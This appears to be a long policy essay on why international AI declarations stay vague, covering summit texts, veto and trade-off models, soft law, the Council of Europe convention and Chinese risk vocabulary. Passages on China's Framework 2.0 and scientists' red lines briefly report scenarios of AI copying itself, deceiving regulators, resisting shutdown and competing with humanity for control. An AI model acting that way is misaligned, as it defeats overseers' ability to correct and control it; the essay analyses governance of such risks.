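Constructive ambiguity gives a phrase two fairly definite readings. The New Delhi endorsers recognised the importance of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". A European official can read that as a description of the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI outright, while an American official can read it as a warning against such laws. Each can decide which frameworks count as "appropriate".

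Drafters also save time by reusing agreed language. In 2024 the American-led and Chinese-led resolutions both contained the phrase "artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". A delegation that accepted the phrase in March could hardly object to it in July. But drafters most readily reuse phrases that nobody minded, and they tend to drop details, as they did with the American list of harms. Reuse can occasionally preserve strong wording too, as when Russia's 2026 draft kept language on human rights close to that of the American-led resolution.

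Some verbs in common statements commit governments to nothing. In New Delhi the endorsers "take note of" a charter on wider access to AI, which the draft circulated by the Council of the EU describes as "voluntary and non-binding". A government could therefore endorse the declaration without endorsing the charter, and even endorsing the charter would not oblige it to do anything. The endorsers also "recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, which means only that they acknowledge it is being built. In their conclusion they acknowledge that the summit "will contribute to strengthening international cooperation", a prediction that doesn't require them to act.

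Finally, drafters can include every party's theme without ranking the themes. The New Delhi preamble lists seven, from "development of human capital" to "use of AI for economic growth and social good". Human capital comes first in that list but sixth in the body of the declaration, so the order doesn't indicate priority. Adding a theme takes little from the other parties, so it is an easy concession. But the list doesn't help a ministry that can fund only one of the seven decide which to choose.

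### A model with invented numbers

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the veto works. Five states are negotiating a promise to test AI models. Each will sign any promise up to a certain strength: 8 for state A, 7 for B, 5 for C, 3 for D and 1 for E.

A text that all five can sign has the strength of the lowest limit, which is 1. If the others leave E out, they can agree on 3, and without D as well they can agree on 5. Multiplying the strength by the number of signatories gives a crude measure of the total effort:

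| Signatories | Strength of the text | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 5 |
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 12 |
| A, B, C | 5 | 15 |
| A, B | 7 | 14 |
| A | 8 | 8 |

A group of three does best by this measure, but the measure treats all states alike. If E is home to one of the leading AI developers, a stronger text without E may do less good than a weak one with E.

Suppose technology transfer is a second issue, and that A and B own the technology while D and E want it. Each unit of transfer makes D willing to accept one more unit of testing and E two more. It makes A and B each willing to accept one less, because they are already giving something up.

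| Units of transfer | A | B | C | D | E | Strongest text all can sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Two units of transfer raise the common promise from 1 to 5 without excluding anyone. A third unit lowers it again because B thinks it is giving too much.

Adding the second issue can also weaken the agreement. Suppose B regards the technology as a military secret and vetoes any transfer. D and E have told their parliaments that they will not accept testing without a transfer, so their limits fall to 2 and 0. The five states then recognise the importance of both subjects but promise nothing on either. If they had discussed testing alone, they would have agreed on a text of strength 1.

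In practice, negotiators have mostly traded wording. In the General Assembly's resolutions of 2024, poorer countries got a passage on technology transfer, but only "on mutually agreed terms", and the safeguards in the American-led text apply "where appropriate". So neither side delivered much or had to trust the other to deliver. Such trades are also awkward to make in a single text. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a multilateral agreement offers every state the same terms, whatever its costs of complying. Bilateral deals can suit each partner better, but states have to negotiate each one separately.

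### Is a wide agreement bound to be shallow?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, gave the classic argument for distrusting easy agreements. Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties, with little need for punishment. Downs and his co-authors replied with a story about a school board member who has cut the music budget. She doesn't notice that her orchestras now play easier pieces, so when she counts no more wrong notes at their concerts than in a district that kept its funding, she concludes that rehearsals are useless.

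Treaties might look successful for the same reason. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In the invented model, if E was going to test its AI systems to strength 1 anyway, the five-state text has no depth for any of the five states.

In a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed cuts get deeper. To sustain a cut of 5 percent, each country must threaten two periods of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Signatories of an AI declaration risk only embarrassment if they break it, so this argument implies that they will choose very easy commitments.

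The prediction depends on states having something to gain from cheating. A state may get ahead by quietly skipping costly safety tests that its rival performs. It has much less reason to break an agreement to use the same testing methods as its neighbours, so a specific agreement on methods should be easier to keep.

Downs and colleagues also suggested that small groups can cooperate more deeply if they leave out the states that would often have to break the rules. But they did not claim to have proved a general trade-off between breadth and depth. They answered "We do not know" to the question of whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem and building a community.

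Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off between wide membership and deep commitments comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If a treaty can set a different target for each member, adding a reluctant state need not weaken what the others promise. His example can be read as five states that pollute shared water, where without a treaty four would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2.

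| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Fifth state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | About 3.5 | About 2.2 |

The fifth state gets a lenient target, yet three of the others cut more than they would without it, because its reduction benefits them and the proposer can ask them for something in return.

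Gilligan's result depends on the strong assumption that the treaty fails if any invited state refuses. In his example, the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, enjoying the cleaner water without paying for it. A state could be similarly tempted to stay out of an AI testing agreement and let others bear the burden of caution.

In the invented model, if each of the five states promised its own limit, their total effort would be 24, compared with 15 under the best uniform text. That assumes A would still promise 8 while E promised 1, which A's companies would surely resist. Gilligan points to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which gave each member its own target. AI declarations contain no such individual targets. All signatories accept the same words, and drafters allow for differences by writing "as appropriate" without stating what is appropriate for whom. The closest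 equivalent in the summit series is the Seoul pledge, under which each company chooses its own thresholds, but nobody negotiated them.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, also doubt a simple trade-off between depth and participation, calling it "too simple and probably misleading" because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific an agreement is. The ministers in Seoul, for instance, were quite specific about the dangers but not about their own duties. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists when a large and varied group first makes a trade agreement, but expect it to disappear in follow-up agreements. At the AI summits, however, the later texts were vaguer. One reason may be that each host chose a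 new theme and guest list, so governments were partly starting again every time.

### The case for soft law

The term "soft law" refers to agreements that are not binding, or are binding but loose, though Guzman and Meyer note in *International Soft Law* (2010) that scholars do not agree on the concept. The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal see good reasons for states to choose soft law. They compare agreements by how strongly they oblige the parties, how precise they are, and how much power they give a third party to interpret or apply the rules. Hard law is strong on all three, and soft law is weaker on at least one.

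On one account, soft law is easier to agree on than hard law, takes away less sovereignty, helps parties with differing interests compromise, and copes better with uncertainty. States that don't yet know how a rule would affect them can start with a loose commitment and learn from experience.

Uncertainty is a decent defence of the Bletchley Declaration's vagueness. In November 2023 nobody knew which tests would reliably reveal a dangerous model, and a precise requirement might have locked in the wrong test for years. The defence is weak for the New Delhi text, because by February 2026 governments had two international scientific reports and a dozen company frameworks to draw on. They still wrote less about risk than they had in 2023, a change that sovereignty and compromise explain better than uncertainty does.

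### The four summits compared

The table takes the most specific government text with wide support from each summit, and the firmest smaller agreement made alongside it.

| Summit and signatories | US signed | China signed | Most specific undertaking | Smaller agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023: 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | To encourage developers to be open about plans for dangerous capabilities | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies back testing before and after release |
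| Seoul, 2024 (ministers): 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | To identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals hoped for before Paris | Companies promise to publish thresholds and, in the extreme, hold models back |
| Paris, 2025: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | To start the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Nine countries found a platform for public-interest AI |
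| New Delhi, 2026: 90 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | None; endorsers note or recognise voluntary initiatives | Companies promise to test models in more languages |

The pattern roughly fits the model. The most exact text on risk had the fewest signatories, China not among them, and the text with the most signatories had the least content. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that analysts had expected this lack of content because the summit's focus was broad and earlier summits had made vague promises.

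Four cases are too few to prove much, however. Bletchley and Seoul had almost the same number of signatories, so that number does not explain the difference between their statements. China's absence from the Seoul statement might explain it, but the Seoul drafters also had six more months of work to build on. The American government also changed between Seoul and Paris.

### Paris and the UN vote as tests

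The refusals to sign at Paris do not fit the model very well. If the most reluctant state limits a text, the Statement should have been stronger without the United States. It was arguably stronger on the UN and the environment, because it kept passages that the Americans had reportedly wanted removed, but it was weaker on frontier risk than either earlier text.

Timing partly explains this. All EU governments had approved the wording days before the American refusal became public. By then, any concessions to Washington were already in the text, and France could not easily have removed them. A statement can therefore keep concessions made to a country that does not sign it.

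In the model, no state ever rejects a promise for being too weak, but Britain refused to sign the Paris Statement, saying that it lacked clarity on governance and did not go far enough on security. If B will not sign anything below strength 2 and E still accepts nothing above 1, no wording can satisfy both. Britain's minimum cannot have been very firm, though, since Britain endorsed a vaguer text a year later.

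The UN vote of November 2026 more directly tests whether the veto keeps statements vague, because the Russian draft needed only a majority. Its sponsors could therefore keep language against a few companies and states monopolising AI, which the United States would hardly have accepted. The draft passed in committee, though as of 25 November the full Assembly had yet to vote.

The sponsors did not use this freedom to write a precise text. The draft mostly affirms the UN's role and general principles, and Zambia abstained because funding for poorer countries to attend the next Dialogue was still not secured. So the veto cannot be the only cause of vagueness. Precise wording would not have bound anyone, and sponsors who want a large majority have reason to keep a text general even when they can lose some votes and still pass it.

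### A binding treaty and its exceptions

One international agreement on AI is meant to be binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. The Council's members negotiated the convention for two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

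The treaty's negotiators had many of the same difficulties as the drafters of declarations. A December 2023 draft published by the Council of Europe still has two alternative passages on privacy, one of which leaves open whether to say a "right to" privacy or "protections for" it. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly (PACE) acknowledged that accommodating different legal and political traditions had made the provisions general and abstract.

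The convention also leaves out a great deal. The European Commission (2025) describes three exclusions:

- National security activities fall outside it, although states must still conduct them in line with international human rights law and with respect for democratic institutions.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
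- National defence lies outside the Council of Europe's remit altogether.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the first of these a "blanket exemption". The convention's drafters had less freedom to soften the duties than drafters at a summit, so they narrowed the activities the duties cover. The General Assembly had to exclude military AI even from non-binding resolutions.

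Another difficulty was whether the treaty should cover private companies, which build most of the leading AI systems. PACE had always wanted it to. The negotiators settled on a clause requiring states to address the risks from private actors "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of the Convention". Opinio Juris objected that such unclear rules make the law less predictable.

States have read the clause differently. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". This resembles constructive ambiguity in a summit declaration, except that each party has put its reading on record. Endorsers of the New Delhi text do not have to say how they interpret "appropriate policy frameworks".

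The convention is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council member states. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it, in May 2026. Most signatories have so far only signed, which commits a government to far less than ratification does.

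### Worthless, or a first step?

The evidence for calling vague texts worthless comes mostly from other fields. Downs and colleagues describe how governments reached consensus on a Mediterranean protection plan by removing every meaningful limit on dumping, and how pollution then increased. They also question the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which defenders of the New Delhi summit cite as a success that grew from untidy beginnings. Most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, so the Protocol may largely have recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

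*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, credits the early summits with the companies' safety commitments, the international scientific report and the national safety institutes. According to the paper, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments made at those summits, and meeting regularly helped because governments in Seoul could ask companies to present their frameworks in Paris. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report, so they are not disinterested, and they wrote the paper before the Paris summit.

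Even if they are right about the summits, that is little evidence for or against the vague declarations. The testing plan and the company pledge were separate from the declarations and had fewer parties. Britain and the United States had also announced their institutes before the Bletchley summit ended, and would probably have set them up without a declaration.

The UN provides a better example of a vague text that led to results. The Global Digital Compact of 2024 committed to creating a Scientific Panel but was vague about what the Panel would do. Two ambassadors soon had the job of settling the details, and within two years the Panel had published its first findings.

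Whether a statement puts someone in charge and sets a deadline seems to matter more than whether its wording is strong. The Seoul ministers set a deadline for shared risk thresholds but put nobody in charge, and there is no sign of a joint proposal. The New Delhi endorsers named several platforms and playbooks but set no deadlines. A few cases cannot establish a rule, but on this evidence the New Delhi declaration is a less promising first step than the Compact was.

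Velasco and colleagues proposed to keep both breadth and depth by dividing the summits in two. Countries with advanced AI and the leading companies would negotiate about the most capable systems, and a larger group would discuss AI in the public interest. In the invented model, this is roughly like leaving out D and E but giving them their own meeting. The split would probably produce more exact texts on frontier risk. But most developing countries would sit in the second group, away from the talks on rules that they most want to influence, and the first group would lose the chance to trade technology for stricter testing.

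A vague or weak rule can also last a long time before a better one replaces it. From 1954 governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but Downs and colleagues recount that discharges were three to thirty times the limit for over two decades. In 1978 governments began to require tankers to carry separate ballast tanks instead. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port and detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Similarly, somebody with the authority to look can more easily check whether a developer has tested a model before release than whether it has managed the risks "as appropriate".

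## Whether one state's idea of AI risk can be put in another's terms

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The change would have been hard to explain in Chinese, which usually uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". Governments that disagree about whether AI is mainly a safety problem or a security problem might find it easier to agree in a language that uses one word for both, or they might only appear to agree.

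### One word for safety and security

In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank linked to the industry ministry, published a blue book on AI *anquan*. Its preface compares it with network *anquan* and data *anquan*, which English speakers call cybersecurity and data security. Chinese officials thus encounter the dangers of AI as a new addition to the security problems their ministries already handle. The preface also argues that the industry can grow well only if *anquan* is at the core of its "development flywheel", which gives economic planners a reason to care about *anquan* too.

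The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and context usually shows which one a writer intends. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for international security, prints Chinese and English side by side. It translates *anquan* as "safe" in a passage on how AI must develop, and as "security" in a passage on terrorists who learn about weapons from AI and threaten "peace and security". Both translations are sensible, but English readers see safety and security as separate subjects, while Chinese readers may see them as one.

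The Chinese term for "loss of control", *shikong*, is harder to translate. Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote the glossary, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese literature. His main source, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, uses the word for two different dangers. One is AI escaping human control. The other is the authorities losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons because extremists can get it from a model. English speakers would call the second danger misuse, so they may misunderstand a Chinese diplomat who uses *shikong* to warn about it.

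Li proposes that an AI system is out of control when it fails to pursue the objectives people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is very broad and arguably covers a chatbot that gets a sum wrong.

He also suggests borrowing two legal tests for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as supporting it, and "effective control" only if it ordered the particular acts. A company that sets an AI agent's task and supplies its computers probably has overall control, but it would rarely have effective control, even when everything was going well, because the agent chooses most of its own steps. Two governments using different tests could therefore agree to report every loss of control and still disagree about whether one had happened.

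### What Chinese officials write about loss of control

TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the country's main internet regulator guided the work and that contributors included research laboratories, Alibaba and Huawei. The Framework is non-binding guidance.

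The document does not rule out that AI could suddenly become far more intelligent than expected, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control, a scenario far more dramatic than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also calls for developers to test regularly for a potential loss of control.

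The passage on weapons suggests that the committee changed its position, or at least its wording. Siddiqui and colleagues found that in 2024 the same committee mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a draft standard, then removed the reference from a later draft. A year later, the committee included the subject again in more detail.

Loss of control is only one of nearly thirty risks in the Framework, and Sheehan and Singer point out that China's binding AI rules have so far dealt mainly with political content. They also think Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in speeches.

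The drafters were probably writing mainly for other Chinese officials and developers. TC260 released the text during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. The first version led to a draft list of technical standards within about four months, and some standards on labelling AI content have since taken effect. Officials have less reason to exaggerate a worry when instructing their own regulators than when addressing foreigners.

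Sheehan and Singer also suggest a motive, which is that an AI system beyond human control would be beyond the party's control too. If so, Beijing does not need Western arguments about existential risk to want an off switch. It could also use the same switch to silence a chatbot that criticises the government, which a Western safety researcher might not welcome.

Chinese officials presented the Framework differently to foreign readers, restating a document about risk in the terms that developing countries use. In Geopolitechs' English account, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator's statement connects the Framework with multilateral cooperation and sharing the benefits of technology with the whole world.

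### Translation, persuasion and ambiguity

Suppose state A fears loss of control and wants state B to accept a test for new models, while B mostly fears falling behind. A has three options:

- Persuasion: A convinces B that loss of control is likely, so B's fears change.
- Frame translation: B keeps its own fears, and A shows that the test would help with them, for instance by telling B's hospitals which foreign systems work.
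- Constructive ambiguity: both sign a promise of "appropriate evaluation", and each goes home with its own idea of what that means.

Asking both governments what would count as breaking an agreement shows whether its text translates one state's idea of risk into the other's terms or is ambiguous. They give the same answer if the translation succeeded, though they have different reasons for caring, and different answers or none if the text is ambiguous.

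The idea of translating between framings has a precedent in sociology. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues, 1986) examines how religious, peace and neighbourhood movements bring their view of a problem into line with that of possible recruits. In frame bridging, organisers link two compatible but previously unconnected views of an issue, which is the closest match to translation between states. In frame extension, they add the recruits' concerns to their own programme. South Korea did something like this in 2024 when it put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, and it met the common complaint that the original cause had been diluted.

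However, a diplomat needs their government's permission and can't act on conviction alone, as a recruit to a movement can. Bridging two frames also works only if they are compatible, and a sceptic about AI diplomacy would dispute that they are.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people in a legal dispute can agree on an outcome, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Summit drafters tend to move from the particular to the abstract, so when they cannot agree on a particular test, they write that testing is important.

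In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein adds that people make useful agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", and that these agreements help countries adopt constitutions. Courts can later decide what a constitution's phrases mean, but nobody has that role for the New Delhi declaration.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas applied the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement to AI policy. They were writing about two camps of scholars, one worried about present harms and the other about more distant ones. They thought such an agreement suited cases where action was urgent but the dispute was unlikely to be settled soon. For example, both camps might support limits on military AI, each for its own reasons.

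Stix and Maas acknowledge three drawbacks of this kind of agreement. The parties have not explored where their agreement ends, so a new question can break it unexpectedly. Agreeing early can also cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. And careless drafters may agree only that developers should be responsible, without agreeing on any certificate or test. Stix and Maas call that last outcome, which fairly describes several summit texts, the worst of both worlds, because the parties have stopped arguing about principles without producing a policy.

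### Agreement on practice between cultures

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to cooperation between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. It claimed that some of the apparent conflict comes from misunderstanding, and that where the disagreement is real, people can often still agree on practical rules.

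Their evidence for the first claim includes Western accounts that described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it was a patchwork of separate schemes. They also quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who observed that Chinese researchers usually know English and can follow English-language work, while English speakers seldom have access to Chinese work. An American official is therefore more likely to misread Framework 2.0 than a Chinese official is to misread an American plan.

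For the second claim they cite human rights, which people have justified from both Western philosophy and Buddhism. They also cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it is a poor example because no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. The treaty shows that states with different values can agree when none of them has to give anything up.

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objects that rules with so many possible justifications may be too "thin", meaning they no longer demand much. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule is sturdier if several traditions support it for their own reasons. Both points can hold, because having several reasons makes a rule sturdier in general, but each government usually relies on only one or two of them. If a state accepts testing because it comes with free equipment, it may lose interest once the equipment arrives, and other states may then wonder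 why they should continue.

### Three attempts by scientists

Scientists have made the most sustained attempts to describe AI risk in terms that rival governments accept. The largest is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of a panel to advise on the first full edition, published in January 2025. But Yoshua Bengio and the other independent experts had the final say over the text.

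This arrangement let the writers report disagreement without negotiating a shared position. On loss of control, they wrote that some experts find it implausible, others think it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe. A government can accept that sentence whatever it believes, as it could accept an ambiguous declaration, but readers can learn from it what the dispute is about.

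Governments then did little with the report, so accepting a description of a danger evidently commits them to very little. At the Paris summit a few weeks later, banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. China, Britain and the EU backed the report's second edition in February 2026, but the United States did not, according to TIME. Later that month all four endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk".

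The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial meetings of scientists, mostly Western and Chinese. Signatories of their statements have included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI. These statements are far more specific than any summit declaration. Wasil and Durgin report that in 2023 the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The scientists also proposed "red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one. A later statement from Beijing named some of these lines, including AI that copies itself without help and AI that deceives regulators.

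These scientists could be specific partly because they were not committing any government to anything. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul described similar dangers, and in 2025 a Shanghai laboratory published its own red lines. The scientists may have influenced both, but other people were promoting the same ideas at the time. No government seems to have adopted the spending target.

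The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 is narrower still. More than 100 researchers, including Americans and Chinese, met in Singapore and agreed on priorities for technical safety research, which they sorted into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems after release. They looked for research that would benefit even rivals if shared, such as better ways of measuring risk. The consensus doesn't require any government to adopt a rule, so officials could welcome it without changing anything, and it is hard to link any state's research budget to it.

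ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues would probably see these efforts as the work of an "epistemic community", a network of experts who give governments a shared understanding of a problem. They cite the arms control specialists who did this for Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. An obvious weakness of the AI network is that many of the same people keep appearing. Bengio took part in all three efforts and now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel. This overlap helps keep the vocabulary consistent, but a government that distrusts his circle can dismiss all of this work at once.

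### Testing as help for poorer countries

Another approach is to offer safety work to developing countries as capacity-building. A ministry that buys foreign AI needs people who can check whether it works, and the same people could look for dangerous behaviour. Incident response also suits this approach. China's computer emergency response centre was one of the two bodies that released Framework 2.0, and many other countries have a similar team. A government with little interest in runaway AI may still want that team to know how to respond when an AI agent gets into a hospital's records.

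RUSI offers as a historical model the conference that governments held in Geneva in 1955 on the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Technical experts came to discuss the benefits, and according to the article this drew attention to nuclear safety and led to a lasting forum at the height of the Cold War. But India later made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing methods for testing AI could carry a similar risk, because experts who learn how to test a model for dangerous abilities also learn something about how to bring those abilities out.

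So far, governments have done little more than promise to take this approach. The backers of the Bletchley testing plan spoke of supporting testing by poorer countries only "as appropriate". The presidents of South Africa and Kenya signed the Finnish-Norwegian call of 2026, but signing it has not yet required either country to test anything.

Velasco and colleagues thought a summit agenda covering both the benefits and the dangers of advanced AI could attract more participants without losing its focus. They may be right about attendance, but countries that come for the benefits will expect to receive some of them.

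### "Test models before release" in four versions

Most governments could agree to the request "test models before release". The table restates it for four audiences in terms of the concerns each would probably have.

| Audience | Reason to test | Main question | Who sees the results | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | To fix a danger while the company still can | Does it help make weapons, deceive its operators or copy itself? | The company, perhaps a safety institute | The company adds safeguards or delays |
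| Security ministry | To know what an enemy could do with it | Can it break into networks or leak secrets? | Officials with clearance | The ministry restricts it, and may want it for itself |
| Developing state | To avoid buying something that doesn't work | Does it work in local languages, on affordable equipment? | Every government that might buy it | The state asks for a better or cheaper version |
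| Rights regulator | To prevent unlawful treatment | Does it treat some groups worse, and can people appeal? | The public | The regulator forbids that use |

A hypothetical new model is very good at finding faults in software, works best in English and will soon help banks decide on loans. The developer finds that it could assist hackers, adds safeguards and considers the problem solved. The security ministry wants the list of software faults kept secret until someone has fixed them. The regulator cannot accept secrecy about the loan decisions, because a rejected applicant needs evidence to challenge the bank. The regulator also cannot learn everything before release, since much depends on how each bank uses the model.

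The developing state complains instead that nobody has checked whether the safeguards work in Hausa. It might also oppose the whole scheme if the tests cost too much for its own start-ups ever to pass, which is roughly what Pakistan's foreign minister meant by gatekeeping.

The United States and China already have a milder version of this problem. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both wanted to standardise evaluations and run them before and after release. But in the American documents, which date from the Biden years, the test was whether a model made it easier to build a weapon than it would be without AI. A Chinese state-linked benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model that repeats a fact from a chemistry textbook might fail the Chinese test but pass the American one, because the fact is already available. A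 model that helps someone fix a failed experiment without ever naming a banned substance might pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

All four audiences could still accept an arrangement that gives a named outside laboratory access to each new model for a fixed period before release. The laboratory could publish a description of its tests and send sensitive findings only to the governments concerned. Each state could pay for further tests of its own. Denying the laboratory the agreed access would be a breach that everyone could recognize.

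However the purpose of testing is worded, the four would still disagree about who may stop the release. The developer, the ministry and the regulator would each claim that power, and the developing state would have no way to claim it.

### If the real dispute is about power

A sceptic could go further and argue that governments understand one another perfectly well. On this view, Chinese officials who raised export controls in the Geneva talks of 2024 understood what "safety" meant but wanted chips. American officials who reject a UN role want to keep their freedom of action, and would still want it however the UN's work was described. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because of money for delegates, and better wording would not have paid for their travel.

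ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues concede part of this, doubting how far cross-cultural projects can shape the behaviour of the United States, China and their largest companies. Their evidence that outsiders can influence the powerful includes Google's decision not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 employees protested. The protest put pressure on Google because the company needed those employees, and had little to do with finding a description of the problem that everyone could accept.

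Rivals can compete for power and still share a few narrow interests. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety to prevent unintended detonations while they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 likewise went ahead days after the United States tightened its chip controls.

The reply is sound, but it is only limited evidence for the value of translation, because both superpowers could see the danger of an accidental nuclear explosion without having it put in their own terms. Translation is more useful where the shared interest is harder to see, for instance where a development ministry and a safety institute both need someone to test a model in Hausa. It can help governments find such interests, but it cannot create them or stop a state from wanting chips.

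### What would tell the two apart

The evidence so far doesn't show how much the wording matters. The United States gave its endorsement in New Delhi after the vocabulary changed, but the endorsement committed it to nothing. Norway voted against the Russian draft, probably more because Russia sponsored it than because of how it framed the issue. China called for risk-based testing in October 2023 but did not back the plan that a smaller group agreed at Bletchley two weeks later. This is consistent with a dispute over who runs the tests, but it is unclear whether anyone asked China to join.

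Better evidence would come from cases where only the wording or only the money changes. If a government rejects a duty, then accepts the same duty in new words without receiving anything in return, and later carries it out, the wording mattered. The obstacle was money if the government accepts the original wording once somebody pays. Zambia could provide a small test before the second Dialogue in May 2027 if someone funded its delegates and checked whether its position changed.

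A similar approach could help identify the reason for the testing dispute. The countries that backed the Bletchley plan could invite China to join it as it stands. If China refused, they could propose the same tests, run by Chinese laboratories with methods both sides have checked. If China accepted the second offer, that would suggest it had objected to foreign control of the testing. A second refusal would be harder to interpret, since China might dislike the tests themselves or want something in return.

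A dispute would be informative too. If Washington tightened chip controls again and Beijing stopped using the incident channel, Beijing had probably wanted it as leverage. If Chinese officials kept reporting accidents throughout the dispute, they presumably had their own reasons for wanting the channel.

The most useful evidence of whether Chinese officials take loss of control seriously may come from China's domestic rules, which aren't written to impress American negotiators. TC260 could turn the Framework's passage on loss of control into a binding standard, with tests for whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown. That would suggest serious concern, because Chinese developers would bear the cost of complying and regulators would have to delay some models. If the committee writes binding rules only for political content and labelling, the passage on machines competing with humanity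 for control will look more like a list of risks officials had read about than risks they intended to regulate.
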